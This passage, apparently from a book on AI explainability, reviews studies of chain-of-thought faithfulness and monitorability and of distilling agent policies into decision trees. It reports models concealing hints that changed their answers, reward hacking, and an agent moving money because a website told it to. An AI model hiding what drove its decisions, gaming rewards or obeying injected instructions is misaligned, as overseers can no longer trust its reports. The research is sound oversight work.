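Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased prompts by attributing an answer to an authority figure or by arranging the examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models followed these cues without mentioning them.

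Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that did, and found that they usually failed to mention hints that had changed their answers. The tests used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard sets of exam-style questions. Some hints appealed to a user's opinion or to consistency with an earlier answer. Others hid the answer in a visual pattern, in metadata or in what looked like the grading code, or presented it as information obtained improperly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer could not treat thoroughness as a sign of faithfulness. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the chains of thought a little more faithful,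 but the improvement then stopped. When training instead led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Newer measurements

Young repeated the test on 12 open models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

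So low faithfulness is not a fixed feature of reasoning models. But models were least open about hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) and to a user's opinion (53.9 per cent), which is a problem for customer service because a persistent customer supplies both. Young had expected models to be least open about metadata and grading code.

The exact figures depend on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. In separate work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is too large to result from the choice of method, but the order of the models in between may well depend on it.

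Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A more mundane explanation is that a final answer is a summary, and the models weren't asked to mention the hint in it. Either way, a shop that stores only the agent's messages to customers loses most of this evidence.

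Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure for 11 leading models, which mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. Excluding one model with very few trials, the rate ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 48.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta counted every trial, whether or not the hint had any effect, which weakens the figure as evidence of unfaithfulness. If a model works out the answer without using a wrong hint, its explanation can leave out the hint and still be faithful.

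In Mehta's study, telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no measurable difference to how often they reported hints. Telling them to report any hints raised the rate to 100 per cent, but they were also scored as reporting hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points. Some of those false positives may come from the scoring, which looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and so would count "I notice no hints here" as a report.

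When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes 99.4 per cent of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have noticed it only then.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might do better when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary answers. If a model answers "yes" to both "is X larger than Y?" and "is Y larger than X?", and gives a different line of reasoning for each, at least one line of reasoning did not produce the answer. The paper finds that reasoning models generally do better than others on such tests but are still not entirely faithful.

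### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole method. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so writing it out as a sequence of sentences always leaves something out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

Researchers applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One test replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain of thought was contributing to it. By this measure, more than 20 per cent of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test counted as faithful in many settings, and up to 60 per cent in one. The researchers also found that part of a hint's effect passed through chains of thought that never mentioned it, perhaps because these emphasized points in favor of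 the suggested answer.

In another experiment, they sampled many chains of thought for each question. For Google's small Gemma model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign of incompleteness, since more attempts bring the missing reason to light. The argument is weaker than the number suggests. If each text mentions the hint with probability 0.13, independently of the others, the chance for 16 texts is

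$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A model that leaves out the deciding factor 87 per cent of the time would therefore get the same score. Extra samples hardly helped for hints in metadata or visual marks.

A missing hint does not make the rest of the text false, but the distinction between unfaithful and incomplete text matters less to the reviewer than it does in theory. She has one chain of thought for the jacket, not 16, and if it leaves out the customer's false claim about a colleague, she will miss the problem either way.

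### Why the text is still worth reading

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argues that an agent's reasoning is worth monitoring even though it is unreliable. An automated monitor can read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the agent behaved well. The paper gives two reasons to expect such a monitor to catch misbehavior.

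One reason is necessity. As with the pallets in the warehouse, the model has to write out a long series of dependent steps, so if a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, some of it will appear in the chain of thought. The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasons even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues quote misbehaving agents that stated their reasons outright, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads this can stop the transfer, whereas one that sees only the payment call has little evidence that anything is wrong.

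The argument from necessity covers only part of the shop's procedure. An agent needs several reasoning steps to work out a refund with discounts and credits, but it needs none to skip the identity check. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions take little reasoning. The violations that require the least thought, such as breaking R1, are also the easiest to block with code. A monitor would be more useful for judging questions like whether the agent gave in to pressure.

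This has led researchers to measure monitorability separately from faithfulness. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehavior from the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two components, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

Korbak and colleagues also warn that monitorability may not last. Training that rewards only results could make the text drift from readable English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good could teach a model to write for appearance. New kinds of network might reason in lists of numbers without writing anything down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from a body set up by the large AI companies, also describes the method as valuable but fragile. OpenAI's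 *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the record of a rule explains

A hybrid agent gives the reviewer firmer evidence about part of the decision. Suppose the shield's entry for the jacket reads "R2: 12 < 30, passed". She can check whether the date mattered without a hint test, by changing 12 to 34, running the same code again and seeing the payment blocked.

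*Logic-LM* (2023) uses this property for logic puzzles. As in Amazon's checks, a language model translates and a solver does the reasoning, so the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct.

What the entry for R2 does not explain is why the agent proposed a refund. The customer might have wanted a larger size. The condition for the payment can be written as

$$\text{paid} = \text{proposed} \wedge R_1 \wedge R_2 \wedge R_3.$$

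As in the tablet case, a failed rule fully explains a block. If the payment goes through, every term had to be true, including "proposed", which came from the network. The rules would also have permitted a refund of ten dollars, or none, so they don't explain why the network proposed this one. The table shows what the reviewer can find out about the jacket.

| Question | Purely neural agent | Agent with a shield |
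|---|---|---|
| Did the agent pay, and how much? | Read the log | Read the log |
| Did the payment comply with R2? | Work it out from the log afterwards | Read the result of the check |
| Would the agent pay on day 34? | Test it many times | No, if the shield works |
| Why a refund and not an exchange? | Read the chain of thought, with caution | Read the chain of thought, with caution |

The more symbolic rules determine an agent's actions, the more fully those actions can be explained from the record of the rules it followed. For example, an agent in a fixed workflow verified the customer because verification is the first step, and that is the complete explanation. The tradeoff for this clarity is that the workflow is rigid.

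Leung and colleagues make a similar claim for goal graphs. They argue that a trace through the graph is a path through an explicit structure rather than a story told afterwards, so a supervisor can see which prerequisite was missing when a plan fails. This is true if software uses the graph to accept or reject steps. In their Minecraft agent, however, the model only read the graph as text and then wrote its own plan. A plan that matches the graph doesn't show whether the model followed it link by link or recalled a familiar recipe, which is the kind of question researchers use planted hints to investigate. Even if software enforces the graph, the trace can be wrong when the model misjudges which goals it has met.

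### Turning a network into a tree

If the network's part of a decision is hard to understand, one remedy is to replace the network with something readable. Researchers have done this for agents that play games and control simple machines. They first train a network, because networks learn well, and then copy its policy (how it chooses an action in each situation) into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

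The best-known method is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works like this.

1. The network plays, and software records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes take it into situations that the network would have avoided, and the network labels each one with the right action.
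4. The software adds these examples to the collection and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because a tree that has seen only expert play has no examples of how to recover from an error. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is costly. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the network expects after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is what it expects from its own choice, the weight is

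$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

On an open road, the best action might be worth 10 and the worst 9, so the weight is the difference, 1. At the edge of a cliff, the values might be 10 and −90, for a weight of 100. The tree can then use its few questions on the states where the choice of action matters most. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from the same procedure without weights, but still not the best possible for their size.

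A tree can express only nested questions. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, search for a short program instead. They define a small programming language, train a network to drive a simulated racing car, and look for the program in that language that behaves most like the network. The programs they found drove more smoothly than the networks and did better on tracks unseen in training. Verma and colleagues say only that the programs passed "some significant performance bars", so the programs did not match the networks on everything.

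Such a tree or program is a faithful account of the agent's behavior only if it chooses the agent's actions. If the network still chooses them and the tree only explains them, the explanation is again post-hoc, and it will be wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree.

### How readable the result is

Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, contrary to the usual assumption that people can read trees but not networks. To explain why, he distinguishes two kinds of simulatability, one based on the work needed to follow a single decision and the other on the size of the whole model.

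In a tree, these come apart quickly. A full tree that asks 10 questions on each path has

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

possible endings. To find out why the agent paid for the jacket, the reviewer follows one path and reads 10 questions. To find out whether the agent could ever pay without verifying the customer, she has to check every path that ends in a payment. With 20 questions per path there are more than a million endings, although a single decision still takes only 20 steps. For this reason *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees before it calls them simulatable. A program can search all the paths for her, of course, but then she is relying on verification and not on her own understanding.

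Tests of interpretability with people are rare because they are slow and expensive. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that showed people a formula and asked them to pick its output from several options and to say how the output would behave as one variable changed. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) says that some older user studies found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations, and that others found that size affects how easy models of the same type are to understand.

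Kohler and colleagues tried to measure interpretability without human participants. They copied expert networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, for tasks ranging from balancing a pole to Atari games. They wrote each policy out as plain Python, one operation after another. They used the time the program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the file as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

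Trees did better on time, but small networks sometimes did better on size. The type of policy with the best balance of readability and performance varied by game. It was a small network in a game about landing a spacecraft and a tree in Pong. In the landing game, Kohler and colleagues could simplify the policy up to a point without reducing its reward.

They say their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of the user studies. That is modest support, because the two measures disagree about trees and networks, so one of them would match almost any finding. A processor's time also ignores meaning. One of their examples controls a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$,

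$$\begin{aligned} y_0 &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\ y_1 &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\ y_2 &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054, \end{aligned}$$

and pushes left, does nothing or pushes right, depending on which score is highest. Near the bottom of the valley, at $x = -0.5$, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. A car moving left at the same speed gets 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can simulate this policy. It takes a few more tries to see that it roughly amounts to "push the way the car is already moving", which is what a reviewer would want to know.

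Larger inputs reduce readability the most. The number of values that describe a situation was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run. Some fairly readable policies could play Pong, which needs 20 values. In Seaquest, a submarine game that needs 180, none of the simplified policies reached the target score.

A refund conversation would be much harder to distil into a tree, because it can contain thousands of words whose meanings depend on one another. A shop could plausibly distil a narrow decision, such as whether to offer a refund or an exchange, if the inputs were a few fields like the price and the reason for the return. Staff could then edit the tree, whereas changing NeSyPr's compiled procedures requires retraining. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports game-playing programs that matched the original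 networks and that people could explain and edit. But in the shop's case, a neural network would still have to read the customer's message and fill in the reason for the return.

### Whether reviewers do better with a hybrid agent

None of these studies compared how well people understood the records of a neural agent and those of a hybrid one. Leung and colleagues rate symbolic procedures above trained ones for inspection and for diagnosing errors, but they describe the ratings as conceptual expectations and did not test them with reviewers. The closest evidence is the user study by Vatsa and colleagues, in which a formal tool helped people review changes to access policies. The participants read the policies themselves, not records of an agent following them.

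The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Two groups of reviewers would check the same refund cases. One group would see a purely neural agent's log and chain of thought, and the other would also see a shield's checks. Some cases would contain planted errors, including a few where a wrong label had led the shield to pass a payment. The researchers would count the errors each group found, its false alarms and the time it took, and ask all the reviewers to predict what the agent would do with the next customer. The cases with wrong labels would be the most informative, because a reviewer who sees "R1: passed" may stop looking for errors.
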